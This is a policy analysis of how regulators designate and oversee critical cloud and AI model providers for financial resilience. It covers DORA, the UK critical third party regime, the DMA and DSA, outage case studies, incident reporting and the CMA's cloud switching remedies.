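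The council considers the total value of the transactions that a utility processes, its exposure to the institutions it deals with, its links with other utilities and the likely effect of its failure. The council can designate a utility only by a two-thirds vote that includes the chair, and the utility can ask for a hearing. In July 2012 the council designated eight, including the Depository Trust Company, which holds and transfers securities, and the operator of CHIPS, a system for large payments between banks. It did not designate Visa or Mastercard. Both handle an enormous number of payments, but most are small, and the law addresses losses and cash shortages that spread between institutions.

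A model provider does not settle transactions, so Title VIII of the Dodd-Frank Act could not cover it without an amendment. The law's criteria are still a useful template because they focus on what passes through a system rather than how many customers it has. For a model provider, the equivalent might be the value of the payments its model screens each day.

The other American form of designation applies to a whole sector. The legal definition of critical infrastructure, which dates from 2001, rests on how vital a system is to the country. There are 16 recognised sectors. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has proposed four criteria for adding another:

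1. The assets, systems or networks in the sector provide common functions to the economy, government or society.
2. Disruption would have debilitating effects.
3. Existing rules and institutions do not adequately manage risks across the sector.
4. The sector would benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

In its August 2026 proposal, Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that AI meets all four criteria. It defined the sector to include model developers, data centres, chip designers and manufacturers, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. Designation would also bring these companies under a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, giving them at least one binding duty.

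The government has refused similar requests. In 2024 President Biden renewed the list of sectors without adding space systems or the bioeconomy, although CISA had proposed evaluating both. Officials explained that space was already part of many sectors and that the risks to the bioeconomy were not distinctive enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that AI has no regulator comparable to those for space, and that it faces unusual threats such as the theft of model weights. This reply answers the bioeconomy objection fairly well but is less convincing on space, because the group's own case depends on AI being interwoven with finance, energy, defence and other sectors.

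Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, said in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) that the government would probably cover the most advanced models one day, either as a new sector or within an existing one such as information technology. Designated sectors get threat intelligence, cybersecurity software and help with incidents, often for free. Hayden also expected agencies to fight over which one would lead.

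Matthew Mittelsteadt raised a more basic objection in the Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks* in early 2024. The 2001 definition doesn't limit what can count as vital, and agencies have stretched it to cover perfume makers, vanpools, casinos and the country's 2.1 million office buildings and shopping centres. By CISA's figures, three of the 16 sectors account for 25%, 20% and 17.4% of the economy. Some of that may be double counting, but even after a large correction the three sectors would make up much of the economy.

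Mittelsteadt attributes the breadth to the system's original purpose, which was sharing information about threats after the attacks of September 2001. Sharing information with too many companies does little harm. But if Congress uses the same definition for regulation, companies cannot tell whether the rules apply to them, officials have to set priorities without guidance, and a bill meant for a few vital systems may cover much of the economy. His example is a 2023 Senate bill on AI in critical infrastructure that could have covered driverless taxis.

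Mittelsteadt wanted Congress to write into law a much shorter list of systemically important infrastructure. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the lead agency identify systemically important entities within the AI sector, which would partly meet the criticism. But Mittelsteadt warned against leaving the list to an agency because the agency could lengthen it over time. Either way, naming the sector postpones the choice of companies, which the other laws make directly.

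### Gatekeepers and large search engines

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU competition law for large digital platforms. It applies to a fixed list of services, including search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing. The European Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets three conditions:

- It has had annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion for three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion, and offers the same listed service in at least three member states.
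- That service has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- The service has had that many users in each of the last three years.

AWS and Microsoft's Azure do not meet the thresholds, although they are the two largest cloud services in the EU. User counts work well for a social network, where every user has an account. They are harder to apply to a cloud or a model provider's API, because the direct customers are businesses, and the people who use those businesses' apps may not know which cloud or model the apps run on.

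The Commission can also designate a company that falls below the quantitative thresholds. To do so, it must investigate and show that the company has a significant impact on the EU market, provides an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and holds an entrenched and durable position. It opened investigations of AWS and Azure on 18 November 2025. On 25 June 2026, it provisionally concluded in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) that it should designate both.

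The Commission cited as evidence the two services' turnover, their investment and capacity compared with competitors', the high cost of leaving them, and their leading position over many years. TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* puts AWS's share of the European market at 30% and Azure's at 25%. The Commission also found that AI tools and partnerships had become a decisive factor in customers' choice of cloud. Amazon's partnership with Anthropic can therefore count as evidence for designating Amazon without bringing Anthropic under the law.

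The final decision has been delayed. In early October, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that it would come in November. On 30 November, CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* quoted people with direct knowledge who expected it within weeks. By 4 December, the Commission had not announced a decision. If it designates AWS and Azure, they will have six months to comply.

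Before designating a model provider under the DMA, the Commission would have to show that the provider's product falls within the law's list of services. EU lawmakers wrote that list before ChatGPT's release, and it does not mention foundation models. An AI chatbot might count as a search engine or a virtual assistant. Classifying an API as cloud computing is more doubtful, because the customer buys the model's answers, not general computing capacity.

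The Digital Services Act (DSA) has a much simpler test. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million users, about three and a half times the threshold.

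This is the first designation on the list that concerns a model provider's own product, but it has little to do with how much businesses depend on that provider. The DSA addresses risks such as illegal content and harm to minors. The Commission counted people who use ChatGPT, so a bank that sends OpenAI's API a million requests a day would add nothing to the total.

### One provider under four tests

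An invented provider, Tern, shows how far the answers can diverge. Tern offers the public an assistant that can search the web, and sells businesses access to its model. Suppose the following:

- Tern's assistant has 60 million monthly users in the EU. The company has EU turnover of €2 billion a year and is worth €50 billion.
- Of 4,000 EU banks, 240 buy the model directly for critical functions. They hold 5% of all bank assets, and none is systemically important.
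- Another 300 banks, with 20% of assets, buy it for critical functions through two clouds. They include a global systemically important bank. A systemic clearing house also buys through one of the clouds.
- For 440 of these 540 banks, moving to another model would be highly difficult.
- In the UK only nine banks use the model, all through the same two clouds, but three of them are among the country's largest and use it to screen payments.

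Under DORA, Tern passes step one only if the authorities trace the resale of its models. Direct contracts give it 240 of 4,000 banks, or 6%, with 5% of assets and no systemic customers, so it fails. Adding the customers of the two clouds raises its share to 13.5% of banks and 25% of assets, and gives it the required systemic customers. On this count, 11% of all EU banks would find it highly difficult to leave Tern, and the authorities can go on to the questions of judgment. The Commission's regulation lets the authorities assess subcontractors, but they can only count subcontractors that the banks have recorded.

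The UK Treasury would not have to calculate a percentage. Nine banks is a small number, but the Treasury could reasonably conclude that financial stability was at risk if three of the largest could not process payments during an outage. Regulators' existing oversight of the two clouds would not settle whether to designate Tern, because the clouds cannot stop Tern from withdrawing a version of the model or changing how the model answers.

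| Test | What decides the case | Result for Tern |
|---|---|---|
| DORA, direct contracts only | 6% of banks, 5% of assets | Fails step one |
| DORA, with resale | 13.5% of banks, 25% of assets, systemic customers | Passes step one, then judgment |
| UK critical third party | Payments at three of the largest banks | Probably qualifies |
| DMA, by numbers | €2 billion turnover, €50 billion value | No presumption |
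| DMA, by investigation | Proof of an entrenched position as a gateway | Unlikely while close competitors exist |
| DSA | 60 million users of the assistant | Qualifies if the assistant counts as a search engine |

A small change in the facts can alter the result of one test without affecting the others. If Tern closed its public assistant, it would fall outside the DSA, but the banks would depend on it just as much. If investors doubled its value to €100 billion, it would pass the DMA's test of financial size, but no bank would be more exposed. A regulator therefore has to decide which harm it wants to prevent before it picks a threshold. The DORA and UK tests are by far the closest fit for outages, but they cover only the financial sector, so a provider that most of a country's hospitals relied on, but none of its banks, would pass neither.

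### How designation goes wrong

Authorities often designate late. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had monitored the risk from outside suppliers since 2017, and in 2021 it concluded that reliance on a few of them could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight. Parliament passed a law to provide that oversight in 2023, the detailed rules took effect in January 2025, and the first designations took effect in July 2026. Cloud suppliers changed little over those years, so the delay did not make the list wrong. But the lead in the model market can change within months, so a five-year process could designate providers that are no longer dominant.

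Relying on older data adds further delay. In some cases the European authorities may use information that reached them by 31 December of the year before the assessment. If a bank started using a model in January 2026, that use might not be counted until the 2027 assessment. If that year's list came out in November, as the first one did, it would appear 22 months after the bank started using the model. UK regulators will receive more regular information from 18 March 2027, when new rules on reporting incidents and outside suppliers take effect.

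Designating early also has drawbacks, since a young company has to pay for compliance and may turn out to be unimportant. How serious these drawbacks are depends on the duties imposed. A duty to report outages is cheap and easy to lift, and the UK procedure for removing a company from the list limits the damage from a mistaken designation. Duties to supply competitors or restrict prices require stronger evidence because they could discourage the newcomers that would make designation unnecessary.

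Regulators can also overlook a supplier because it sits behind another. On the day the EU published its list of 19 designated providers, an outage at Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for many websites, disrupted services around the world. Cloudflare was not on the list. A-Team Insight, a financial technology publication, contrasted the designated companies with the unlisted ones behind disruptive incidents. Morgan Lewis suggests that the authorities could monitor such companies through the subcontracting arrangements of designated providers. This only partly works for model providers, because a cloud provider can tell a regulator how it manages its contract with Anthropic but cannot explain why a new version of Claude misclassifies transactions.

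Regulators can also make the less obvious mistake of designating the wrong legal entity. A large company consists of many legal entities, and the one that signs contracts may not be the one that makes decisions. The EU named Oracle Nederland B.V., while the UK named Oracle Corporation UK Limited. For Bloomberg and IBM, the EU named the American parent, but for Amazon, Google and Microsoft, both jurisdictions chose subsidiaries in Luxembourg or Ireland. The UK Treasury said it had tried to identify the most relevant entity in each case. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators' control over cloud providers could remain limited although the EU's list includes EU subsidiaries.

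The gap between the company that sells the service and the company that controls it would probably be wider for a model provider. An Irish subsidiary might bill European customers while a parent in San Francisco trains the models, runs the API and decides when to retire a version. If the authority designates only the subsidiary, it can demand documents, but from staff who have no control over the models. It may struggle to enforce an order abroad if it designates only the parent. It could designate both, or designate the subsidiary and require a binding commitment from the parent. Before deciding, it should find out which entity could restore an old version of the model outside working hours.

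Finally, an authority may designate one company and leave out a close competitor. Microsoft has complained that the Commission's DMA investigation overlooks the growth of Google's cloud. Maruccia's *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers* reports that the complaint also covers the growth of Google's Gemini AI services. Microsoft would gain if Google faced the same rules, but the complaint has some basis, since Google's share of the world cloud market has been rising. The Commission could answer that AWS and Azure have led the European market for years and that the DMA requires a durable position.

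DORA and the UK regime cover all three large cloud providers, which makes sense because a bank can depend heavily on the third-largest supplier. Leaving out a provider matters more when the duties concern competition, because those duties change what designated companies may do to win customers. If an authority placed such duties on OpenAI but not on Anthropic or Google, deployers might move to the other two for reasons unrelated to quality or price. The authority can reduce this risk by assessing all close competitors at the same time and publishing its reasons for each one it leaves out.

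## Duties to keep the service running

More than 40% of the incidents that UK financial firms reported in 2025 involved an outside supplier, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA confirms new incident reporting and third party rules*. A bank can plan for such failures but cannot repair a supplier's data centre, which is the main argument for resilience duties. These duties require the supplier to keep a service running, test it, report incidents and recover from them. The UK's rules for critical third parties place these duties directly on the supplier. DORA places most of them on banks and insurers, which pass them on through contracts. Payment systems have had similar duties for longer, with a fixed target for recovery time.

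### The duties in order

The UK regulators explain in joint guidance that their rules aim to make failures rarer and less harmful (Bank of England, 2024). Most of the duties cover only "systemic" services, meaning those whose failure could threaten the financial system. However, a general duty to be open with the regulators covers all of the supplier's services, as Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* points out.

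Within 12 months of designation, the supplier must map the people, buildings, software, power supplies and subcontractors that each systemic service needs, and record how they depend on one another. The map must be detailed enough to reveal single points of failure. The supplier must update it at least once a year and after any significant change, such as a new key subcontractor.

The supplier also sets a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each service. At least one measure of disruption must be a length of time, and the limit must cover periods of peak demand as well as ordinary days. The regulators do not prescribe a number, so a supplier could choose a generous limit that makes a slow recovery look acceptable. However, it must tell its customers the limit, and a large bank could object.

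Next, the supplier tests whether it could stay within the limit in severe but plausible scenarios. It runs the first tests within 12 months and repeats them at least annually. In each test, the supplier assumes the disruption has already happened, so nobody can dismiss a scenario as too unlikely. The guidance suggests testing for the loss of a key subcontractor, a ransomware attack, a power failure, and a fault in the middle of a major update. The supplier can make a scenario harder by setting it on a public holiday or at a time of peak demand. It must also rehearse its incident plan with a representative sample of customers, first within 12 months and then at least every two years. Customers may decline to take part.

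Before changing a systemic service, the supplier has to assess, test and approve the change. The regulators also expect it to plan how it will respond if the change causes an incident, which may mean reversing the change.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Incident Reporting* (2025) rules require the supplier to send an initial report to the regulators and the affected firms as soon as practicable after an incident. This report needs to contain only what the supplier knows at that point, and updates and a final report follow. Under DORA, the bank or insurer must notify its own authority within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An update is due within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within a month of the update. Fixed deadlines are easier to enforce, but a bank can report only what its supplier has told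 it.

Finally, the supplier assesses itself. An interim assessment is due three months after designation, before the map or the first tests, so the regulators can decide what to look at first. The supplier then submits an assessment every year and gives its customers a version without the most sensitive material. The guidance warns against an excessive "good news culture" and cautions that a certificate may confirm that a recovery plan exists without showing that it works. The supplier discusses its main risks with the regulators at an annual review meeting, according to Linklaters (2026).

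DORA achieves similar results through requirements on financial firms and oversight of their suppliers. Financial firms map their own technology, set recovery times for each function and test their continuity plans at least once a year. The most important firms also hire testers to attack their live systems at least every three years. The European overseers examine whether a designated supplier manages its technology risks soundly and then make recommendations.

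### The two-hour aim in payments

Central banks and securities regulators agreed on a stricter standard for payment systems in 2012, in the *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures*. The operator must have a second site and a plan designed to restore critical computer systems within two hours. The plan must also allow the operator to complete settlement by the end of the day, even in extreme circumstances. In 2014 the ECB wrote both requirements into a binding regulation for systemically important payment systems in the euro area.

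The end-of-day requirement exists because banks use incoming payments to fund outgoing ones. If a system stops overnight with payments half finished, a healthy bank can run short of cash. A regulator can set one recovery time for payment systems because they all do much the same thing. Cloud companies sell hundreds of services, some of which customers could do without for a week, so it is reasonable for the UK to let each supplier propose its own limits.

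### How overseen services performed

| Service | Duration | What failed | Direct oversight at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa Europe, June 2018 | About 10 hours | A switch, and the handover to its backup | Yes, Bank of England |
| TARGET2, October 2020 | About 10 hours | Software in a network device | Yes, ECB |
| AWS, October 2025 | About 15 hours | Automated updates to an address record | No |
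| Google Cloud, October 2026 | 6 hours 8 minutes | Power supply and generator controls | Yes, UK and EU |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | 23 hours 50 minutes | Gateway servers for email | Yes for the company, unclear for the service |

Visa Europe told the House of Commons Treasury Committee in a letter that part of a switch in its main data centre had failed in a way that stopped the backup switch from taking over. A second data centre could have carried the whole load, but the faulty system kept trying to synchronise with it and slowed it down. Across Europe, 5.2 million of 51.2 million card transactions failed. The Bank of England ordered an independent review and then directed Visa to carry out all the review's recommendations.

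The euro area's central banks ran TARGET2, which settled large euro payments between banks. TARGET2 and its sister system for securities had five major technical failures in 2020. The longest began on 23 October with a software defect in a network device from an outside supplier. The consultancy Deloitte reviewed the failures for the ECB and made recommendations on how the operators tested changes, switched to backup sites and kept banks informed. The operators were public bodies with no shareholders to satisfy, but they still missed the two-hour recovery aim by a wide margin.

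The AWS outage began in northern Virginia on the night of 19 October 2025. Two automated processes that maintain the internet address of a widely used database interfered with each other and left the address record empty. Software that needed the database could no longer find it, and other AWS services failed in turn. The EU designated AWS four weeks later, and the UK did so in July 2026.

Google's London outage on 20 October 2026 was the first significant test of the EU's rules, according to UA.News' *European regulators ask Google about cloud outage affecting banks*. Google Cloud (2026) has published an unusually full account. The data centre had two power feeds. Staff had disconnected one for repairs after a generator test six days earlier revealed problems. When an underground cable fault cut the other, the generator controller still detected voltage on the line leading to the disconnected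 feed, so it never started the generators. The batteries ran out within minutes.

Power returned to the data halls after about 80 minutes, but Google needed nearly five more hours to restore most customers' workloads, mainly because it had to check and repair storage first. Google divides its London region into three zones so that customers can keep a backup in another zone. If the three carry equal loads, losing one adds 50% to the load on each of the others. Work from the failed zone used up the spare capacity in the other zones, and some customers who had paid for a backup could not start it. For one database service, the automatic switch took up to 95 minutes to begin.

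ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* reports that Revolut's customers could not pay by card, withdraw cash or transfer money for several hours. Google had been under UK oversight for just over three months. Its interim self-assessment had been due a week earlier, but the company had until July 2027 to complete its map and first tests. The outage is therefore weak evidence of how well the UK duties work once a supplier has carried them out.

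A brief power fault can cause a long outage. In July 2026, a three-millisecond voltage drop left some Google services in the Netherlands unavailable for 14 hours and 55 minutes, according to Google Cloud (2026).

*Microsoft Outage Explained* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) attributes the Microsoft outage to a combination of three faults. An update in July had left a defect in the servers that direct traffic to Microsoft's email service, but the defect stayed dormant until newer machines increased the load. About 15 hours before the outage, the company's Teams service moved its traffic back to the same servers. Barriers meant to contain a failure then broke down, and each server that stopped added to the load on the rest. More than 80% of the servers were affected at the peak. Engineers had to disconnect them in batches, repair them and reconnect them gradually.

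Microsoft was under direct oversight in both jurisdictions, but outsiders cannot tell whether the email service counts as systemic, because the FCA announcement of the UK designations lists companies and not services. Some of the worst effects were in hospitals, which cancelled operations and went back to paper records. Financial regulators have no duty to protect hospitals, even when they oversee the supplier.

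None of this shows how many failures the duties prevented. When an operator finds a weak generator in a test and fixes it, the public usually doesn't hear about it. There is also no fair comparison group, because authorities choose the largest suppliers, whose outages attract the most attention. Oversight may also increase the number of known incidents by forcing suppliers to report them. Still, overseen services can be down for most of a day, and backups often fail when they have to take over. A regulator should therefore test the handover to backups at full load, and include partial failures like Visa's.

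### The arithmetic of a backup

Deployers usually protect themselves against outages by using a second provider. A service that is available 99.5% of the time is down for 0.005 × 8,760 hours, or about 44 hours a year. If a second provider is equally reliable and the two fail independently, both are down at the same time for 0.005² × 8,760 hours, or about 13 minutes a year.

Now suppose both providers run in one cloud region that is available 99.9% of the time. If u is the share of time each provider is down through its own faults and c is the share of time the region is down, both providers are down for c + (1 − c)u² of the time. With u = 0.005 and c = 0.001, that is about nine hours a year, nearly all of it caused by the region's outages. Adding a third provider in the same region would save only about 13 minutes a year, far less than moving one of the two to a separate cloud.

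Shared failures of this kind have already happened. In June 2025 Google added a feature to the system that checks customers' usage limits, and a rule with blank fields then made the system crash repeatedly. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that the outage lasted about seven hours and also hit OpenAI and the internet company Cloudflare, whose customers then had problems. Business Standard's *Microsoft 365 outage continues as company sees limited recovery in services* (2026) reports that the Microsoft outage of November 2026 disrupted the connectors that let OpenAI's and Anthropic's products reach Microsoft 365 data. Contracts with both AI companies would not have helped a bank whose assistant reads its email.

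The 13-minute figure is also based on switching providers instantly. If outages last 3.6 hours on average, 44 hours of downtime a year means about 12 outages. A deployer that needs 20 minutes to switch each time loses about four hours a year, even if its second provider never fails.

Automatic retries can make a failure worse. Software usually resends a failed request, so with three retries each, 100 failing requests become 400. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a classification of failures in systems that use several model providers, includes retry rules that amplify a brief fault. It also lists usage-limit counters that never reset, which could leave a deployer blocking its own requests after the provider has recovered. In Google's June 2025 outage, systems restarting at once overloaded the equipment they relied on. Engineers normally prevent this by making each system wait longer after every failure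 and varying the waits randomly so that retries spread out.

An open-weight model running on the deployer's own computers does not depend on the shared cloud. Notebookcheck (2026) recommends one for this purpose but accepts that small local models perform less well than large ones. A weaker model may be good enough to sort urgent messages during a three-hour outage.

### How often model services fail

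Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, assembled the broadest record of AI outages so far, mostly from providers' status pages. For January 2025 to October 2026, it contains 709 disruptions at 17 model providers that affected developers and lasted between 1 and 24 hours, with an average of 3.6 hours. OpenAI had fewer disruptions than Anthropic (175 against 303), but they lasted longer on average (about 5.1 hours against 2.8), so the two providers' totals were similar, at 887 and 838 hours.

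Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast between ChatGPT and Claude in data up to August 2024 (*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*), so it does not seem to be an accident of one period.

Those hours equal between 5% and 6% of the period for each company. Many of the disruptions affected only one model, one feature or a fraction of requests; the record would be terrible if every one had stopped the whole service. But Wu's count leaves out disruptions shorter than an hour. The figures therefore don't show the availability that a particular bank experienced.

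Providers' own availability figures depend heavily on how they count partial outages. OpenAI counts a minute of partial outage as 0.3 of a minute, according to Chu and colleagues. Their data imply that ChatGPT was available 99.66% of the time between February 2023 and August 2024 with this weighting, and 99.36% without it. Anthropic had classed all 25 of its API's outages as partial, so the same weighting would remove 70% of its recorded downtime. OpenAI also says on its status page that its figures combine all models, customer tiers and error types, and that an individual customer's experience may differ. An authority that sets an availability target has to specify the counting method first.

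The causes are harder to establish because 95% of the status reports give none. Where providers named a cause, Wu attributes 27% of disruptions to a cloud company or other upstream supplier, 20% to new software or settings, and 19% to too little capacity. If the same share of the 709 disruptions has no stated cause, these percentages rest on about 35 cases. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) used Microsoft's internal records and also found that infrastructure was the main cause of language-model incidents. Repair times differed markedly from those of Microsoft's other cloud services, so a regulator should be careful about copying a recovery target from ordinary cloud computing.

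### What counts as a model incident

The UK rules define an incident as an event that seriously disrupts a systemic service, or that seriously harms the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of customers' assets, such as their data. This definition works well when a server stops, but it leaves unclear whether some problems with models count, so a regime would do better to list the events that qualify as incidents. The thresholds below are illustrative.

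| Event | Possible threshold for a report |
|---|---|
| Outage | 5% of requests fail for 15 minutes |
| Slowdown or rationing | Response times double for 30 minutes, or the provider cuts a customer's agreed volume |
| Unannounced change in behaviour | Accuracy on a fixed set of cases moves by two percentage points |
| Retired version | The provider withdraws a version that a critical service still uses |
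| Shared security flaw | One method of attack works on several deployers' products |

Changes in behaviour are the hardest to define and detect. In August and early September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse while the service stayed up. Anthropic reported that September that one bug had sent requests to servers set up for much longer documents. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first, but after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour. Users complained, but the company's tests did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

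The Bank of England's guidance recognises the danger. In its example, several firms rely on one supplier's AI model, and the model begins to work differently from how its makers intended, with consequences across the financial system. It is less clear whether the supplier would have to report this as an incident, because the service never stops. Explicitly listing changes in a model's behaviour as reportable incidents would remove the doubt.

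Providers can have good reasons to change a model without warning. If someone discovers a way to make a model help with a cyberattack, Anthropic or OpenAI may need to block that method within hours, and the new filter may also block a bank's legitimate questions about fraud. A sensible rule would allow the change and require same-day notice.

Retiring a model version is a planned decision, so rules about accidents suit it poorly. In April 2025 OpenAI gave developers three months' notice that it would remove GPT-4.5 Preview from its API. That is probably enough for a small software company, but a bank that needs nine months to approve a replacement would have no approved model for six months. The UK duties on managing changes and ending services cover part of this problem, and a minimum notice period for versions in critical use would cover the rest.

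Under the UK rules, incident reports go to affected firms as well as regulators. But a model can have thousands of deployers, and telling all of them about a security flaw before a fix exists would probably inform attackers too. The provider could instead tell the regulator at once and give deployers temporary precautions without describing the attack. Denis Beau of the Bank of France has suggested that regulators might eventually set deadlines for installing security fixes, CNA reports.

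### The same duties for a model provider

A model provider's map of its dependencies should start with the model version each critical service uses, then trace the cloud regions, chips and software behind it. It should also cover login systems, billing, usage limits and safety filters, because a failure in any of these can block every request. Google's June 2025 outage, for example, started in a usage-limit check. If a bank buys the model through a designated cloud company and a systemic service depends on it, the cloud company would have to include the model's developer in its own map.

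How much disruption customers can tolerate depends on what they use the model for. Wu compared AI outages with activity on the Ethereum blockchain, where people write programs that trade automatically. On a day with eight hours of disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, about a third fewer traders than usual released new trading programs, though the confidence interval is wide (8% to 51% fewer). Programs already in use kept trading at their normal rate. These traders use AI to write code, and they released much of the postponed work within days. A bank that uses a model to check each payment for fraud could not wait that long.

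For a critical service, the limit should include a time, a minimum speed and a minimum quality. Quality takes more work to monitor than availability. Suppose a model's accuracy in classifying transactions falls from 95% to 93%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% significance level, the provider would need about 2,200 test cases for each version, or fewer if it runs the same cases on both. That is practical for payment screening, but the provider could not do it separately for every deployer, so large customers would have to supply cases or run the tests themselves.

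Scenario tests can draw on past incidents. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. A provider could test one scenario from each group, such as losing a cloud region at peak demand or releasing a version that misclassifies payments. After the faulty release, it would have to restore the old version and show that the errors had stopped. This requires keeping the old version ready to run, which takes up chips that could serve customers. Restoring it may also bring back a security flaw that the new version had fixed, so the provider needs to decide in advance who can approve the step.

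Incident reporting would probably bring the quickest improvement, because providers disclose so little. Only two of the 141 Anthropic incident reports that Chu and colleagues collected included a later explanation of what had happened, and for OpenAI it was 29 of 365. A duty to file a final report would give deployers and regulators the cause of each incident. For changes in model behaviour, the deadline should run from the first credible evidence, including a cluster of similar customer complaints, so that a provider can't avoid it by not looking for problems.

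A two-hour recovery target is realistic for some failures. Chu and colleagues reconstructed a ChatGPT outage in April 2024 in which OpenAI took three hours from starting its investigation to confirming that the service was back. It spent 2 hours 43 minutes finding the cause and ten minutes putting in the fix. Faster diagnosis, or an early decision to reverse recent changes, might have brought that outage under two hours. But if every version the provider still has shares the same defect, reverting to an earlier one would not help, and training a corrected model could take weeks. The recovery plan then has to rely on the deployers, who would need another model, a simpler method or enough staff to do the work by hand.

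The annual self-assessment should break down availability by model version and type of customer, and count partial outages in full. It should also list each change in model behaviour that customers noticed before the provider did. A large bank could then compare the provider's account with its own logs.

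## Duties that let customers switch

A customer unhappy with its supplier's prices or reliability has little bargaining power if leaving would cost more than staying. Switching duties require a supplier to let customers move their data and work elsewhere. The UK and the EU have tried to apply such duties to cloud computing, the UK mostly by negotiation and the EU by law.

### What keeps cloud customers in place

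Less than 1% of UK cloud customers change provider in a year, according to the *Summary of final decision* (2025) by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator. The CMA's investigation examined four possible causes of lock-in, and each calls for a different duty.

The best-known obstacle to switching is the egress fee, the charge for moving data out of a provider's cloud, which a regulator can cap or ban. The CMA's *Appendix M* estimates what customers would pay at list prices to move all their data out once. Spread over a three-year contract, the average was between 0 and 5% of a customer's cloud spending each year, and small customers generally paid a larger share. The estimate excludes discounts, which makes it too high for some customers. It also assumes that data moves only once, so it may be too low for the many customers that run two clouds side by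 side during a switch. Customers that want to use two clouds permanently keep paying the fees.

Technical differences are harder to remove. An application written for one provider's database may need partial rewriting before it runs on another's, and staff trained on one cloud have to learn the next. According to the CMA's *Appendix N*, a large supermarket said that moving even its simplest work would take more than a month. A financial institution expected a switch to take 12 months and tie up about 1,000 employees. To reduce these differences, an interoperability duty requires providers to document their interfaces and support common standards so that services from different companies work together. A regulator has to decide which features the duty covers, and if it standardizes too much, providers have less reason to build anything new.

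Many large customers also promise to spend a set amount over several years in return for a discount. Moving work elsewhere could leave them short of that amount. A regulator could limit these discounts, but the CMA found that competitors could profitably match them and that the discounts did not harm competition in their current form.

The fourth cause is software licensing. Microsoft sells programs such as Windows Server to AWS and Google for use on their clouds, and it charged them more for some of these than it charged some of its own cloud customers. Most customers who already held licences could not take them to AWS or Google. The remedy would be a duty to license the software on comparable terms whichever cloud the customer chooses.

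### The UK investigation

The communications regulator, Ofcom, began studying the cloud market in October 2022 and referred it to the CMA a year later. An independent CMA panel, chaired by Kip Meek, reported in July 2025. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. In basic computing and storage, Microsoft and AWS each had 30–40% of sales across the UK and the European Economic Area, while Google had 5–10%. McCluggage's *Why the CMA must act now on cloud* puts the two leaders' combined share at "roughly 80%", which is the top of the 60–80% range these figures allow.

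The panel found that both companies had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. It calculated that UK customers would overpay by about £500 million a year if prices were 5% above the competitive level, though this was an illustration and not an estimate of the actual overcharge.

The panel advised the CMA's board to prioritise investigating whether AWS and Microsoft had "strategic market status" in cloud services, although it could have imposed remedies itself. This status, the UK counterpart of gatekeeper status, lets the CMA write conduct rules for one company and revise them as the market changes.

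The board decided otherwise in March 2026. Its chair, Doug Gurr, who used to work for Amazon, took no part. As the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) sets out, the board accepted voluntary commitments from the two companies:

- Customers who switch pay no egress fees for at least 180 days, even if they move only one service. The previous limits were 60 days at Microsoft and 90 at AWS.
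- Customers who use several clouds at once pay egress fees that only cover the provider's costs.
- The companies connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.
- Competitors and customers get a clear process for requesting technical information and features.
- UK customers benefit from relevant interoperability standards that the companies adopt under EU law.

The board's main reason was speed, and it kept the option of a formal investigation. But it had seen no material progress on Microsoft's licences, so it chose to investigate the company's business software, including Windows and Office. It also wanted competing AI tools to have a fair chance as Microsoft built its own assistant into those programs.

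Macfarlanes, a London law firm, accepts in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026) that negotiation can be quicker, but points out that it leaves the CMA with no statutory means of enforcing the promises and other companies with no formal right to take part. If the promises fail, the CMA must complete a full investigation before it can impose anything. The Balanced Economy Project, a campaign group, also argues that voluntary promises from large technology companies tend to be vague.

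Meek had left the CMA in January, a year early, reportedly because he was frustrated at the slow pace. But in The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*, he called the board's decision sensible and pragmatic, and said that voluntary changes reduce the risk of a remedy having unintended effects.

The objection about enforcement applies least to the promises on egress fees and most to those on technical work. Both companies agreed to write the terms on egress fees into UK customers' contracts, so a customer charged wrongly could sue. It would be much harder to sue over a poor tool for managing two clouds. For most customers, however, egress fees are a small part of the cost of leaving.

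In October 2026 the CMA reported that both companies had made material improvements but had more to do. It wants progress on identity and access management (the systems that control which people and programs may use which data) and on moving applications designed to be portable. In November it asked developers for evidence on both issues, according to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026), and it will report again in spring 2027.

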